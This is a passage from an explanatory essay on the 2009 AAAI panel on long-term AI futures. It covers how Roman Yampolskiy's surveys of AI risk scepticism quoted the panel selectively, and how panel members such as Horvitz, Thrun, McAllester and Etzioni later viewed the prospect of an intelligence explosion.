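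Those examples support the panel's wish for more research but weaken its wish to reassure people. If eminent scientists can be so wrong about what is possible in their own fields, the public should not take much comfort from another group of them. But two famous mistakes are a poor sample, because experts have also dismissed many ideas that really were impossible, and hardly anyone remembers those dismissals.

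### Yampolskiy's example of denial

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, used the panel for nearly the opposite purpose in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He defined sceptics as people who doubt the AI safety community's consensus on superintelligent AI. They may doubt how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or whether safety research is practical. He then described a more extreme group, "AI Risk Deniers", who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. His next paragraph starts with "For example" and a long quotation from the panel's interim report.

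The panel is far from fitting this description of a denier. Two of its three groups worked on problems such as malware, privacy, liability and unreliable machines. Yampolskiy may have meant the panel as an example of scepticism in general, which fits better, since its members did doubt that the dangers were likely. But they clearly thought research was worth funding.

Readers of the survey cannot see this, because the quotation ends right before "Nevertheless". An early post on an online forum about AI risk made almost the same cut. It quoted the doubt and the advice to reassure the public but replaced the three sentences on research with an ellipsis. Both writers thought experts were too relaxed about AI, and both left out the lines that made these experts look less relaxed.

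Yampolskiy also left out the line that would have helped him most, the proposal by McAllester's group to refocus attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It closely matches one of the sceptical arguments his survey lists, that short-term concerns should come before the safety of machines with general intelligence. His case against the panel would have been stronger if he had quoted this line along with the low likelihood of radical outcomes, and fairer if he had also kept the research.

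Yampolskiy also cited open letters and industry coalitions as evidence of a consensus on AI risk, but most of them date from 2015 or later. In 2009 there was no comparable consensus for the panel to deny. Russell and colleagues supplied the research agenda for one of the letters he cited. Yampolskiy therefore treated the panel as an opponent of a consensus, even though supporters of that consensus had claimed the panel as a forerunner.

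The label matters because Yampolskiy likened the denial of AI risk to the denial of climate change. He thought a sudden rise of superintelligence would be like the world warming by 100 degrees in a week. He also warned that misplaced scepticism takes resources away from safety. That warning is reasonable, but odd to apply to a panel that asked for more research on the behaviour of complex systems. It applies better to the panel's outreach advice, since a public that believes the danger is remote has less reason to pay for protection.

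*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with nearly the same title as Yampolskiy's earlier paper, has a definition that suits the panel much better. It reserves "denialism" for dismissing the dangers, and describes sceptics as people who accept that AI poses some risks, doubt their full extent, and "advocate for further research to better understand them". This description fairly summarises the paragraph that Yampolskiy had cut short two years earlier.

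A sceptic could misuse the passage just as easily by quoting the scientists' "overall comfort" and omitting the research. The quotation would also be much weaker evidence than it looked, because the chairs published no vote or figures. When Etzioni wanted to show in 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat, he polled AAAI's Fellows himself.

### What members said later

Selman's slides are some evidence that, in the years after 2009, some of the panel's members gradually came to see a danger they had once dismissed. Other members kept much the same opinions, and at least one had never shared the panel's doubt.

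McAllester is the clearest example of a member who never shared the panel's scepticism. He was already predicting a chain reaction of self-improving machines in July 2009, before the interim report came out. Someone who read only his later remarks on the subject might think he had changed his mind.

Thrun seems to have stayed close to the panel's public message. In August 2013 he spoke in Beijing at a session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", which Russell chaired. It was part of the same conference series that had hosted the panel's 2009 briefing. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who also spoke at the session, recalled later that month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) that Thrun was "extremely optimistic" and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. She admitted that she was already starting to forget the details.

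The session is evidence that the profession was changing, even if Thrun was not. One speaker was Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, which had no member on the 2009 panel. According to Bryson, the speakers argued about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Russell recommended that AI researchers organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons, and do better than the physicists had. Although the session was on a Friday afternoon with no research talks left, the hall was fuller than for many of the main lectures.

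Andrew Ng was more sceptical than the panel. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he thinks the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be meaningful and gives priority to immediate, better-defined problems. That priority matches the outreach advice of 2009. But some panelists had expected technical work to clarify how likely an intelligence explosion was, and such work would have little point if the future were as unknowable as Ng suggested.

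Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the Mars comparison. According to the reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments already devote huge resources to making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they would breathe. The reply is effective against the idea that the problem is too remote to matter, but less effective against Ng's point about uncertainty. People planning a trip to Mars at least know they will need air, whereas researchers in 2015 knew much less about what a superintelligent system would be like.

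Etzioni's scepticism is compatible with his work on AI safety. Yampolskiy listed him among the sceptics in 2021 and, in the same sentence, called him an early leader in AI safety for his 1994 paper with Weld. That paper is about software that deletes the wrong files. A person can take that problem seriously and still think superintelligence is decades away. Etzioni later founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that detected faked political images and recordings until it announced its closure in January 2025. This was the kind of near-term defence against malicious AI that the panel had recommended. In February 2026 Anthropic bought a startup he had co-founded, but the sale is little evidence of his views on loss of control.

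Thomas Dietterich's public record is harder to interpret. He said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps not the biggest worry, and he served on AAAI's second panel alongside Russell in 2024 and 2025, but neither fact shows how likely he thought an intelligence explosion was.

Horvitz's choice of work changed the most. In July 2009 he compared talk of superintelligence to the Rapture. By 2014 he was asking how dangerous outcomes might arise and how people could prevent them. In 2026 he and Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel, helped write a paper for policymakers on what would follow if automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion. By then the idea was no longer confined to outsiders, and in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had arrived.

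Even so, Horvitz may not have changed his mind much. When he compared a receptionist program to a kite in 2011, his reasoning allowed for engineers to turn a simple machine into a powerful one. By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of that engineering, so he could take an intelligence explosion much more seriously without contradicting his earlier reasoning.
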